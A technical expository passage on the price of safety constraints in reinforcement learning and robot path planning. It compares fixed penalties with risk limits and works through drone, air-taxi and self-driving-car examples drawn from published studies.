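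Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, treat the multiplier as a measure of how hard a constraint is to satisfy, but warn that it changes with the limit. For policies that depend only on the current state, they do not rule out a duality gap under a probability limit. They show that, for long runs, this gap is at most roughly the risk limit times the multiplier of a stricter problem, which limits the average share of unsafe moments. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows under its own assumptions that the gap is zero for a probability limit over an endless run, and that the multiplier generally depends on the starting state.

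### Why a fixed penalty never selects route C

A fixed penalty of c per crossing ranks policies by J(π) − cJ_c(π), which is the Lagrangian with λ = c, apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking. The drone's best route changes from A to B at a penalty of 10 and from B to D at 44.4. These two penalties are therefore the slopes of the price curve.

Route C is never the best route, whatever the penalty. The mix of B and D that meets the 5% limit has the same risk as C but takes 0.78 fewer steps, so it scores 0.78 higher at every penalty. The mix's score is a weighted average of the scores of B and D, so B or D must score at least as high as the mix, and therefore higher than C.

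Route B is the best choice for any penalty between 10 and 44.4 steps per crossing because it lies at a corner of the curve. Returning to A would save only 10 steps for each extra crossing, while moving to D would add 44.4 steps for each crossing prevented. Designers could therefore raise the penalty from 11 to 44 without changing the drone's behaviour, but raising it from 44 to 45 would lengthen the trip from 8 steps to 12 and cut the risk from 10% to 1%.

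At a penalty of exactly 44.4, routes B and D and all their mixtures score the same. The right mixture for a 5% limit is among the best policies, but so is route B, which breaks the limit. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler example. An agent can stay safe for no reward or take an unsafe action that earns some, and a limit on discounted risk lets it take the unsafe action with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of 10 makes this policy optimal, but with that penalty every probability from 0 to 1 is equally good.

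Penalties and limits give the same best scores, because there is no duality gap, but an agent trained with the correct penalty may still break the limit or be more cautious than necessary. This qualifies a claim by Paternain and colleagues that penalties and limits trace the same trade-off curve. Chen and colleagues likewise say that a fixed penalty generally does not guarantee the solution of a problem with a probability limit.

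Outside Markov decision processes, averaging two solutions may not be possible, and a penalty can miss almost the entire curve. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but any penalty on sin x gives either x = 0 or x = π/2. *Algorithms and Differential Game Representations for Exploring Nonconvex Pareto Fronts* (2026) reports the same limitation for weighted sums of two objectives and presents an algorithm that finds the points they miss. A direct limit can also reach these points. For example, if the drone must commit to one route, a 5% limit selects C.

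Ramirez and colleagues also measured how a trained classifier responds to the penalty. The average probability it assigned to one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The penalty that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy, against 84% for a method that adjusted the penalty during training. The researchers concede that a finer search might have found a value between 1 and 2.15 that worked, so the experiment shows only that a suitable penalty is hard to find.

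The adjusting method raises λ when harm exceeds the limit and lowers it when harm is below the limit. A simple version would keep the drone switching between routes. Route B exceeds the 5% limit by 5 points, so λ rises until D scores better. Route D is 4 points below the limit, so λ falls again. These changes balance if the drone uses B in 4/9 of the updates and D in 5/9. Averaged over training, this gives the constrained-optimal mixture, but the policy at any one moment is either too risky or too cautious. Ramirez and colleagues note that the simple method also fails to converge on the cosine example, and they add damping to make it settle.

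### When a penalty can replace a hard constraint

Penalties work better when the limit is set at the lowest harm any policy can achieve. The drone's risk can't go below 1%, so penalties of 45 and a million both select route D. In a finite problem, the curve of lost reward against the limit has a final segment, which ends at the least possible harm. Any penalty greater than the reward lost per unit of harm avoided on that segment gives a policy with the least possible harm and, among such policies, the highest reward.

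The most important case is a ban on failure in a world where complete safety is possible. Massiani and colleagues study agents in deterministic worlds, where each action has only one outcome. They define the viability kernel as the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Outside it, failure is inevitable, though it may not be immediate. They prove that if failure always follows within some fixed time of leaving the kernel, there is a finite penalty for failure above which every optimal policy is both safe and optimal for the constrained task. Larger penalties do no harm in theory, but in practice they can make it harder for a learning agent to explore, or cause numerical problems.

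The proof compares the best possible outcome after leaving the kernel with the worst outcome of staying inside and acting optimally. A large enough penalty makes leaving worse even in that comparison. The agent then behaves as if the actions that lead out of the kernel did not exist, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process in which it never needs to choose actions at random. A positive risk limit does not have this effect, because it permits some trips that end in failure.

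The necessary penalty can be large because the agent discounts it according to how far away failure is. With γ = 0.9 and a failure 20 steps away, a penalty counts for only 12% of its full size, so it must be about eight times larger. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off. If the shelf has length 1, the robot moves at speed 0.2 and the discounting time scale is 1, then by the paper's formula the penalty must exceed 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit of time and 39 for a fall lasting 3.

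The threshold also depends on how the designers write the reward. For a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, Massiani and colleagues found that any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was for reaching the target state. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the target height regardless of its speed, the required penalty was 111, because the satellite could still collect rewards after failure had become inevitable.

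The theorem does not directly cover the drone, since gusts of wind make complete safety impossible. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to uncertain worlds in which some policy can still rule out failure. Where no policy can, they recommend a limit on risk instead and expect penalties for failure to harm performance.

### Slack and the cost of a small tightening

If designers know a policy that is safer than the limit d requires, they can bound how much reward they would lose by making the limit slightly stricter. Suppose this policy, π̄, has harm of at most d − s. The margin s is its slack, and Slater's condition requires that some policy have positive slack.

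To tighten the limit by e, where e is at most s, mix the constrained-optimal policy for d with π̄, giving π̄ the weight e/s. The expected harm of the mixture is at most

(1 − e/s)d + (e/s)(d − s) = d − e,

so the mixture meets the stricter limit. Its expected reward is R(d) − (e/s)[R(d) − J(π̄)]. The best policy for the stricter limit earns at least as much, which gives

R(d) − R(d − e) ≤ (e/s)[R(d) − J(π̄)].

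The loss is at most the fraction e/s of the value gap between the current best policy and the safer one. If the drone's limit goes from 10% to 5%, the current best policy is B and the safer one is D. The tightening e is 5 points, the slack s is 9 points and the value gap is 4 steps, so the bound is 5/9 × 4 = 2.22 steps. The actual loss, 10.22 − 8 = 2.22 steps, equals the bound because the loss grows linearly between B and D.

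The bound depends on which safer policy is used to calculate it. When the limit is tightened from 30% to 20%, route D gives a bound of 10/29 × 6 = 2.07 steps, while route B gives 10/20 × 2 = 1 step, which is the exact loss. The bound also holds only if the drone can mix routes. A drone that must commit to one route loses 3 steps when the limit goes from 10% to 9.9%, although the formula gives a bound of only 0.04 steps.

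*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar bound by mixing visit frequencies in the same proportions. Bai and colleagues scale rewards and values to lie between 0 and 1, so the value gap is at most 1 and the loss at most e/s. They need the bound because their algorithm aims for a slightly stricter limit, to allow for errors in what it learns about the world from samples. In their simulation of a single-server queue, this safety margin kept the learned policy within its limits on average, with a reward similar to that of a version without the margin.

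Slack also limits the marginal price. At the correct multiplier, L(π̄, λ) cannot exceed R(d), so λ is at most [R(d) − J(π̄)]/s. For the drone at a 5% limit, route D has a slack of 4 points and is 1.78 steps longer than the best mixture, so the bound is 1.78/0.04 = 44.4, which equals the actual marginal price. A multiplier can exist without slack. *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* (2025) points out that finite linear programs have strong duality without it, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves the same for a class of long-run average-reward problems. The second paper assumes slack only to keep the multiplier bounded, which its learning algorithm needs.

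As the slack approaches zero, the bound on the loss per unit of tightening grows without limit unless the value gap shrinks too. At a 2% limit, route D has only 1 point of slack, but it is only 0.44 steps longer than the best mixture, so the bound is still 44.4 steps per crossing. Designers who knew only that the gap was at most 6 steps would get a bound of 6/0.01 = 600. General theorems often use such a worst-case gap, so they can greatly overstate the loss when slack is small.

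The true marginal price can also be very high near the end of the curve. Suppose the drone had a fifth route of 30 steps with a 0.9% risk. At a 1% limit, its slack would be 0.1 percentage points. Tightening the limit by half of that, to 0.95%, would add 9 steps to the expected trip, or 18,000 steps per crossing prevented.

With no slack, no policy can meet a stricter limit, so the bound no longer applies and a safety margin against errors is impossible. The multiplier also no longer has a maximum. For the original four routes at a 1% limit, every value from 44.4 upwards is correct. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that an algorithm that learns only from recorded data cannot guarantee zero violations without slack.

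## Why a stricter limit can force a long detour

The lengths and risks of the drone's four routes were invented, but on a real map they depend on where the hazards lie and how far the vehicle might stray from its planned path. A stricter risk limit makes the vehicle keep further from every hazard, which usually adds little to the route. But the stricter limit can also rule out a narrow passage, and the next way round may be much longer.

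### Clearance

No vehicle follows its planned path exactly. Suppose that its sideways error as it passes a hazard has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To keep the probability of a collision at or below δ, the planned path must stay at least

m = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

away from the hazard. Here Φ⁻¹ gives the normal quantile. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, because a normal error with standard deviation 1 exceeds 2.33 with a probability of 1%. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, use this margin to remove chance from the planning problem. Their planner widens each hazard by m and then looks for the best path around the widened hazards, as if the vehicle would follow it exactly.

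Suppose a straight route of length 20 touches the tip of a wall at its midpoint, and σ = 1. If the vehicle instead passes the tip at distance m, it travels two straight legs with a total length of 2√(10² + m²). This calculation counts only the risk at the moment the vehicle passes the tip.

| Risk limit (illustration) | Clearance m | Route length | Detour ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 20.16 | 1.01 |
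| 1% | 2.33 | 20.53 | 1.03 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 20.93 | 1.05 |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 22.14 | 1.11 |

The strictest limit is 100,000 times stricter than the loosest, but its route is only about 10% longer. Each tenfold tightening adds roughly 0.4 units of length. One reason is that normally distributed errors are very rarely large, so the clearance grows slowly as the limit tightens. Another is that shifting the middle of this route sideways by m adds only about m²/10 to its length.

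The extra length per collision prevented still rises steeply as the limit tightens. Going from 10% to 1% adds about 4 units of length per collision prevented, while going from 0.1% to 0.01% adds about 450. The total added length stays small because little risk is left to remove. A limit of zero would need infinite clearance, since a normally distributed error has no maximum. If the error had a maximum, a finite margin would remove the risk.

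The figures for very strict limits depend on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If they instead followed a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, large errors would be more frequent. A 10% limit would then give a route of 20.13, slightly shorter than with normal errors, but a limit of one in a million would need a clearance of 9.28 and a route of 27.28. Designers who have measured only everyday errors cannot easily tell which distribution's figures apply.

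### Jumps caused by a coarse grid

Many planners divide the map into cells, so clearance increases in jumps rather than gradually. Suppose the vehicle in the illustration can move only in four directions between points 2 units apart. It can then pass the wall at a distance of 2, 4 or 6, and each extra step sideways adds 4 units to the route, 2 on the way out and 2 on the way back. The four limits in the table then give route lengths of 24, 28, 28 and 32.

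The risk is 2.28% at a clearance of 2 and 0.0032% at a clearance of 4. Tightening the limit from 2.3% to 2.2% therefore forces the vehicle to the wider clearance, which adds 4 units to its route, but tightening it further to 0.0032% adds nothing. The grid also lengthens the detour. Under a 10% limit, the vehicle travels 4 extra units on the grid instead of 0.16 without it, mostly because it has to turn at right angles.

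The model of movement can also cause jumps. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), a robot reaches the intended cell with probability 1 − ε and slips into each of the two cells beside it with probability ε/2. If ε is 0.1, a robot that passes beside a single hazardous cell has a 5% risk of slipping into it. One row further out, it has no risk if it can steer away after a first slip. A limit of 4.9% therefore forces the robot to move a whole row out, and no stricter limit changes its route again.

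### Closure of a passage

When a vehicle passes between two hazards, moving away from one brings it closer to the other. The safest path through a gap of width w therefore runs down the centre. Its risk is 2Φ(−w/2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the vehicle's position error and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a gap of width 6 with σ = 1, the risk is about 0.27%. If the limit is lower than that, the vehicle cannot use the gap, even though it fits through easily.

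Suppose the straight route through this gap is 20 units long, and the next route around is 50 units long and has no risk. A vehicle that commits to one route travels 20 units under a 0.3% limit and 50 under a 0.2% limit. With a mixed policy, the expected length doesn't jump in this way.

| Risk limit (illustration) | Best single route | Trips through the gap, with mixing | Expected length, with mixing |
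|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 0.2% | 50 | 74% | 27.8 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 37% | 38.9 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 4% | 48.9 |

The lengths 27.8 and 38.9 are averages. Each trip is either 20 or 50 units long, and each trip through the gap still has a 0.27% risk. Choosing the route by coin flip may suit the operator of a large fleet, who sees only averages, but it is of little use to a passenger who wants every trip to meet the limit.

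In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) show that choosing randomly between two policies is enough to achieve the best result under a limit on the risk of a whole trip. After a first violation, avoiding another does not help meet the limit, because the limit only concerns whether the whole trip stays safe. They warn that the results can be "controversial", because the best policy may choose an action that is likely to be unsafe when every safe action gives a poor result.

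A slightly wider gap or slightly more accurate steering can make a passage usable again. To meet a 0.1% limit, the gap would have to be 6.58 units wide, or the standard deviation would have to fall from 1 to 0.91. Halving the standard deviation would lower the risk at the centre to about two in a billion. More accurate steering can therefore save far more distance at a narrow gap than beside a single wall, where it can save at most the small detour for clearance.

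### Published plans at several risk limits

Engineers call a limit on the probability of failure a chance constraint. A path avoids a rectangular obstacle only if it stays beyond at least one of the obstacle's sides at every moment, so the planner must choose which side. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, search for the best path by branch and bound, which discards groups of choices that provably cannot beat a plan already found.

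With these choices fixed, the loss grows smoothly as the limit tightens. The overall loss at each limit is the loss under the best choice for that limit. If the path on the left of an obstacle gradually becomes longer than the one on the right, the vehicle changes sides when the two are equally long, so the route length doesn't jump. It jumps only if a passage closes while the path through it is still the shorter one.

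In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014), a simulated vehicle has to cross a room in three to five seconds. It can go straight through a narrow passage between an obstacle and the left wall, or detour around the obstacle's right side. The planner minimises control effort, the sum of all accelerations, which is roughly proportional to fuel use. Under a 10% risk limit, it chose the passage, with an effort of 1.21. Under a 1% limit, it chose the detour, which tripled the effort to 3.64. Tightening the limit to 0.1% raised the effort by only about 5%, to 3.84.

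These three figures also show that choosing between two plans at random could save a little effort. If the vehicle used the plan for the 10% limit on one trip in eleven and the plan for the 0.1% limit on the others, its average risk would be at most 1%. Its expected effort would be 3.60, compared with 3.64 for the single plan for the 1% limit. For single plans, the curve of expected effort against the risk limit is therefore not convex here, as one would expect when a limit forces a change of route.

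If the route stays open, a vehicle can keep farther from hazards without a long detour. Ono and colleagues compared their planner with an earlier one that treated the vehicle's movements as certain and planned paths along the edges of hazards. They tested three journeys by a simulated air taxi and the approach of a cargo spacecraft to the International Space Station.

| Task | Effort, ignoring uncertainty | Effort, with risk limits | Increase | Probability of failure, before and after |
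|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air taxi, journey 1 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 13.6% | 37.3%, 0.0027% |
| Air taxi, journey 2 | 21.0 | 23.7 | 12.9% | 22.7%, 0.0026% |
| Air taxi, journey 3 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 11.5% | 37.2%, 0.0028% |
| Spacecraft | 7.30 m/s | 7.32 m/s | 0.3% | about 100%, 0.29% |

For the taxi, failure means entering a no-fly zone, and for the spacecraft it means missing a position on its approach. The increases are calculated from the efforts in the paper's table, but its text gives a lower range for the taxi, 9.5% to 12.8%. The taxi also had to meet looser limits on landing at the right airport and reaching scenic areas, so the no-fly zones do not account for the whole increase.

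These increases measure only the effort added by allowing for uncertainty, so they are smaller than the full loss caused by the constraint, as defined earlier. The planner used for comparison already went around the hazards but left no margin for error. A reward-optimal policy would have flown straight through the no-fly zones if that saved fuel.

Ono and colleagues report route lengths for a different experiment, in which a planner on a 100-by-100 grid received a fixed penalty for entering an obstacle. They ran 100 trials with a randomly placed square obstacle. With a penalty of 1, the planner took a straight path of length 1.41 and collided every time. With penalties of 10 and 100, the average path lengths were 1.54 and 1.57, about a tenth longer, and the average collision probabilities were 37.5% and 3.1%. With a penalty of 10, however, the collision probability ranged from 9.6% to 100%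 depending on the obstacle's position, so the penalty did not work as a risk limit.

Varying the limit can also reveal a useful shortcut. *Chance-constrained path planning in narrow spaces for a dubins vehicle* calculates paths for a vehicle with a limited turning circle at a range of collision limits. Some of these paths are "keyhole trajectories" through tightly spaced obstacles, which can be much shorter for operators who accept the additional risk.

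Routes can also change abruptly without a probability limit. *MOAR Planner* (2026) describes software for inspection drones that weighs path length against distance from obstacles, based on settings for several risks. When the setting for wind risk reached about 0.5, with the others at zero, the drone switched from nearly shortest paths to paths that stayed well clear of obstacles.

### Risk allocation

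The limit that matters to an operator usually applies to a whole trip, but a planner has to set a margin at each step. By Boole's inequality, the probability of failing at any step is at most the sum of the probabilities of failing at each one. A planner can therefore give each step t its own limit δₜ, as long as

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T ≤ δ,

where T is the number of steps and δ is the limit for the trip. Ono and Williams call this division risk allocation. The simplest choice is an even split, δ/T per step, but it wastes risk on steps where there is nothing to hit.

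In the wall illustration, suppose the trip has 20 steps, only one of which passes the wall, and a total risk limit of 1%. Splitting the limit evenly across the steps allows a risk of 0.05% at the wall, which requires a clearance of 3.29 and a route length of 21.05. If the planner assigns the whole 1% to that step, the required clearance falls to 2.33 and the route length to 20.53. The even split roughly doubles the extra distance, from 0.53 to 1.05.

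The effect is much larger at a gap. The gap of width 6 has a risk of 0.27%, which meets a 1% limit for the trip. Splitting that limit evenly over 20 steps allows only 0.05% per step, so the planner treats the gap as closed and sends the vehicle on the route of length 50. The extra 30 units are all method loss, because the 1% limit doesn't require them.

Ono and Williams compare good risk allocation to a racing driver's judgement. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver saves the risk for the corner. Their algorithm starts by splitting the allowed risk evenly among the steps and planning a path. It then lowers the allowance at steps where the path does not touch the safety margin, shares the freed risk among the steps where it does, and plans again. The plan never gets worse from one round to the next, though the process may stop short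 of the best allocation.

Ono and colleagues later measured the difference in a task with ten time steps, a 1% limit and an obstacle placed at random in each of 100 runs. The even split needed an average effort of 0.726, about 8% more than the 0.672 of an optimised split. It left nearly all of the permitted risk unused, with an actual probability of failure of 0.02%, compared with 0.95% for the optimised split. The optimised split needed less effort in every run, but took an average of 25 seconds to calculate instead of 0.4. Allowing for corrections during the trip lowered the effort slightly, to 0.666.

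Another method in the same test estimated risk from 100 random samples and needed an effort of just 0.635. But its plans failed 12.4% of the time, far above the 1% limit, so its lower effort did not come from better planning.

Earlier comparisons show larger gaps. Ono and Williams planned the depth of an underwater vehicle that had to stay as close to the seafloor as possible with at most a 5% risk of hitting it. Its average altitude was 99.3 with an older method and 55.2 with optimised risk allocation. In Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation*, the same two methods had average efforts of 0.3502 and 0.0906 over 237 random control problems. The older method splits risk evenly, but it also uses a very cautious bound on the total risk, and its plans failed less than 0.001% of the time in both tests. The 8% difference is therefore better evidence of the loss caused by even splitting alone.

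Even splits of risk remained common for years. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) notes that earlier work in its field assumed a constant allocation, and replaces it with a two-stage optimisation. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) presents an improvement that requires less computation. A vehicle only has to stay beyond one side of an obstacle to avoid it, so the planner can assign no risk to the conditions for the other sides and more to the condition for that side.

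Some recent planners for ground robots avoid having to divide the risk by limiting it at each time step. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) and *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) both do this. An operator who wants a limit for the whole trip must still work out how the risks at each step add up.

Even the best allocation can be too cautious, because the step risks may add up to more than the risk of the whole trip, for example when a drone spends several steps over the playground. In *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints*, Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016) study an even more cautious sum. It adds up the risks along the worst possible path and ignores the chance that the agent never gets that far. If the only risky step has a 10% risk and the agent reaches it on half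 of its trips, this sum is 10%, while the true risk is 5%.

Schmid and colleagues warn that bounds based on Boole's inequality are especially cautious over long trips. Ono and colleagues' measurements suggest the loss from this caution varies considerably between tasks. In the ten-step task, the optimised plans used 95% of the permitted risk, so more accurate risk accounting could have saved very little. The air taxi's plans used only about 27% of the risk permitted for no-fly zones, which suggests some of its additional effort was unnecessary.

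## Two measured cases: a delivery drone and a self-driving car

An agent with a complete map can respond to a safety rule by changing its route, its speed or both. Researchers have measured the losses in simulations of a drone that must keep away from a playground and a car that must take care around pedestrians. The car's losses come from the rules because its policies are exact solutions, but the drone's policies come from approximate searches, which add further losses.

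### A drone in high winds

In an experiment by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a drone carries a heart for transplant to a hospital. The shortest route passes over a playground, where an accident could contaminate children. The map is a grid of 16 cells, and the drone chooses to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time. Wind pushes it in each of the other three directions 10% of the time, according to a shorter account of the experiment in *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024). If a move would take the drone into a wall, it stays where it is.

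The drone loses 1 point for every step outside the hospital and gains 10 points at the hospital. It keeps gaining points while it stays there, so its expected total can reach 142.58. The policy that earns this total takes the shortest route and has only a 0.01 probability of avoiding the playground.

The researchers then required the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, which is a risk limit of 25%. In 100 trips, this lowers the expected number that pass over the playground from 99 to at most 25. They chose this threshold for the experiment and recommend basing a real one on a risk analysis and on what the people affected will accept. Avoiding the playground makes the path almost twice as long even in the best case. Because of the wind, no policy can avoid the playground with a probability above 0.998, so the drone cannot meet a risk limit below 0.2%.

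### Why a path almost twice as long loses so little reward

When the drone avoided the playground almost every time, its expected reward fell from 142 to slightly below 110, a loss of about 23%. At the required 0.75, the best search kept the expected reward at almost 120, a loss of about 15%. Both losses are small for a path almost twice as long, mainly because most of the reward comes from being at the hospital, which the drone still reaches.

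A simplified calculation without wind shows the effect. If the drone flies for n steps and then gains 10 points at every later step, its discounted total is

(11γⁿ − 1) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95, a trip of 6 steps scores 141.7 and a trip of 11 steps scores 105.1. The second trip is 83% longer, but its reward is 26% lower. If the hospital were worth 1 point per step instead of 10, the same two trips would score 9.4 and 2.8, a loss of 71%. As with the delivery reward in the four-route example, the percentage lost depends on how much reward the designers assign to arrival.

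The 0.75 requirement also lets the drone fly over the playground on a quarter of its trips, so it doesn't have to take the long way every time.

### Three searches for a permitted policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of finding a policy that meets the requirement and earns a high reward. One of them, a line search, starts with the policy most likely to avoid the playground and moves towards the reward-optimal policy in 100 equal steps. At step 30, for example, the drone's action probabilities in each cell are a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on the cautious policy and 30% on the reward-optimal one.

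As the policy moved along this line towards the reward-optimal policy, the probability of avoiding the playground fell steadily, dropping below 0.75 at around step 50. The expected reward also fell at first, and only began to recover at around step 40. The best permitted policy on the line was therefore its starting point, which was also the most cautious.

The reward dips because the drone makes a new random choice in every cell. Suppose there is no wind and the hospital is 6 cells away to the west, across the playground, or 11 cells away to the east, around it. Under the cautious policy, the drone always heads east. Under the reward-optimal policy, it takes the shorter route from its current cell, so it heads west from the start, but east once it is at least three cells east of the start. If the drone flips a fair coin in every cell where the two policies disagree, it wanders back and forth.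 It reaches the hospital by the western route on a third of its trips and takes 23.3 steps on average. With a single coin flip at the start, weighted to give the same one-third chance of the western route, the average is 9.3 steps, because the drone then follows one policy for the whole trip.

The other two searches use gradients. A gradient is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise some quantity fastest. The researchers calculated one gradient for the expected reward and another for the probability of avoiding the playground. In the average-gradient search, they changed the policy in the average of the two directions. This raised the probability of avoidance almost to 1 and lowered the expected reward to slightly below 110. The drone was far more cautious than necessary because this search doesn't use the required probability. In a problem with different numbers,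 the same search could have ended below the required 0.75.

The alternating-gradient search uses the required probability of avoidance, 0.75, directly. Each update follows the gradient for avoidance while the drone's probability is below 0.75, and the gradient for reward once it is above. The probability eventually oscillated around 0.75, and the expected reward rose to almost 120. Each update needs only one of the two gradients, which took Abbas and colleagues about 0.3 seconds to calculate. Around 300 updates therefore took 90 seconds. They suggest that a drone could adapt to a new rule while in operation, but say that this needs more thorough testing.

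| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-optimal policy | 0.01 | 142.58 |
| Line search, best permitted policy | close to 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | almost 1 | slightly below 110 |
| Alternating gradient, lowest permitted result | 0.75 | 107.36 |
| Alternating gradient, highest permitted result | 0.75 | 119.05 |

The last two rows come from a test of 25 settings for the alternating search. The settings varied the size of each update and how many of the 64 action probabilities an update could change. In the five settings where an update could change only one probability, the search stayed at the reward-optimal policy and never met the requirement. The other 20 settings all met it, but their expected rewards differed by up to 11.7 points.

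These differences reveal method loss, the reward lost through a poor search. The lowest-scoring permitted policy scored 35.2 points less than the reward-optimal one. Another setting found an equally safe policy that scored 11.7 points more, so at least that much of the loss, about a third, came from the search rather than the requirement itself.

### What the searches say about the true price

The losses found by these searches are upper bounds on how much the constraint reduces the best achievable reward, because no permitted policy gets a higher reward than the constrained-optimal one. The 0.75 requirement therefore reduces the best achievable reward by at most 142.58 − 119.05 = 23.5 points, or 16.5%. Further searching could lower this bound, but this kind of search can't show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

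A later experiment by Makarova and Abbas gives a reason to expect some method loss. Their algorithm changes the action in one state at a time and considers only actions that keep the probability of meeting the requirement high enough. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no single permitted change can improve, but a better policy may still exist if reaching it means changing several actions together. They tested the algorithm on a robot navigation problem with only six states, small enough to find the best policy by checking every possibility. The robot had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85. The basic algorithm did not find the best policy. With occasional random choices added, it did so in at most 42 of 100 runs.

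The windy drone example has 16 cells and four actions in each, so there are about 4.3 billion policies that pick one fixed action per cell. Checking them all would take far more work and would still leave out policies that choose actions at random.

A coin flip at the start provides a simple standard for judging the searches. Suppose the drone follows the cautious policy on three quarters of its trips and the reward-optimal policy on the rest. It then avoids the playground about 75% of the time, and with the rounded rewards its expected total is

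¾ × 110 + ¼ × 142 = 118.

The best search scored only about 1 point more. Of the 20 settings that met the requirement, 16 scored below 116, so most of them did worse than a coin flip between two policies that the researchers already had. (The exact value of the coin flip is slightly lower than 118, since the cautious policy scores a little under 110.)

Choosing at random between two policies gives a better bound. One setting produced a policy that avoids the playground with a probability of 0.82 and earns a reward of 117.69. If the drone follows this policy on about 91% of trips and the reward-optimal policy on the other 9%, it avoids the playground 75% of the time and earns about 119.8. This is more than any of the 25 settings achieved while meeting the requirement. The requirement therefore reduces the reward by at most about 22.7 points, or 16%, provided the designers accept a drone that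 deliberately takes the risky route on one trip in eleven.

### The detour to the checkpoint

The drone's map also contains a checkpoint, where staff can inspect the cargo for safety. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered a rule that lets the drone fly over the playground if it visits the checkpoint. The drone can satisfy this rule by either avoiding the playground with a probability of at least 0.75 or visiting the checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.9. They looked for a policy of each kind and kept the better one.

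Avoiding the playground gave just under 120, while visiting the checkpoint gave less than 40. The researchers attribute the poor result to the drone's lack of memory rather than to the inspection itself. The drone's policy depends only on the cell it is in, so it has to follow the same rule in a cell whether or not it has already visited the checkpoint. It therefore cannot switch to the faster northern route after the inspection.

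According to the researchers, visiting the checkpoint would be the better choice if the policy could change afterwards. A drone with memory would score more than about 119, so roughly 80 of the 102 or more points lost at the checkpoint come from the policy's lack of memory, not from the rule. Recording in the state whether the drone has already visited the checkpoint would remove this part of the loss and at most double the number of states.

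### A self-driving car with different rules

Svegliato and colleagues simulated a car that drives between places in a city. At each place, it chooses a road, sees whether pedestrian traffic there is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2), and then picks a speed. The speed limits are 25 miles per hour on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways. "Low", "normal" and "high" speed mean 10 miles per hour below the limit, at the limit and 10 above it. A turn takes 5 seconds, and every 10 miles per hour of acceleration takes 2 seconds. The reward depends only on time, so without any rules the car takes the fastest route at high speed.

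The researchers gave the car three kinds of rules, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- Prohibitions, after divine command theory, ban high speed, or both high speed and normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic.
- Duties, after the theory of prima facie duties, require careful driving and also smooth driving, which rules out low speed in light traffic. Each breach of a duty adds a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance of 3, 6 or 9.
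- Examples, after virtue ethics, restrict the car to actions that a model driver has taken. The cautious examples use normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. Further examples avoid highways and populated places such as the school and the college.

The losses in the table are prices of morality, the largest loss in any state, as percentages of the unconstrained policy's value.

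| Rule | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high speed | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| No high speed, and no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Cautious examples | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Cautious examples, avoiding highways and populated places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

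The stricter prohibition and the cautious examples give identical figures because they lead to the same driving. The prohibition would also allow the car to drive slowly in light traffic, but that only wastes time.

### Slower driving and changed routes

Most of the rules only make the car drive more slowly. In the routes that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, a car under the stricter prohibition takes the same three roads from home to the office as the unconstrained car (Gray Street, Service Road and Sunrise Highway), so all of its lost reward comes from driving more slowly.

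This loss depends heavily on the type of road. A ban on high speed adds 40% to the driving time on a city street, where the car slows from 35 to 25 miles per hour. It adds 22% on a county road and only 13% on a highway. The losses of about 15% on tasks 1 and 2 would fit trips mostly on fast roads, and the 20% loss on task 3 would fit a trip with more slow roads.

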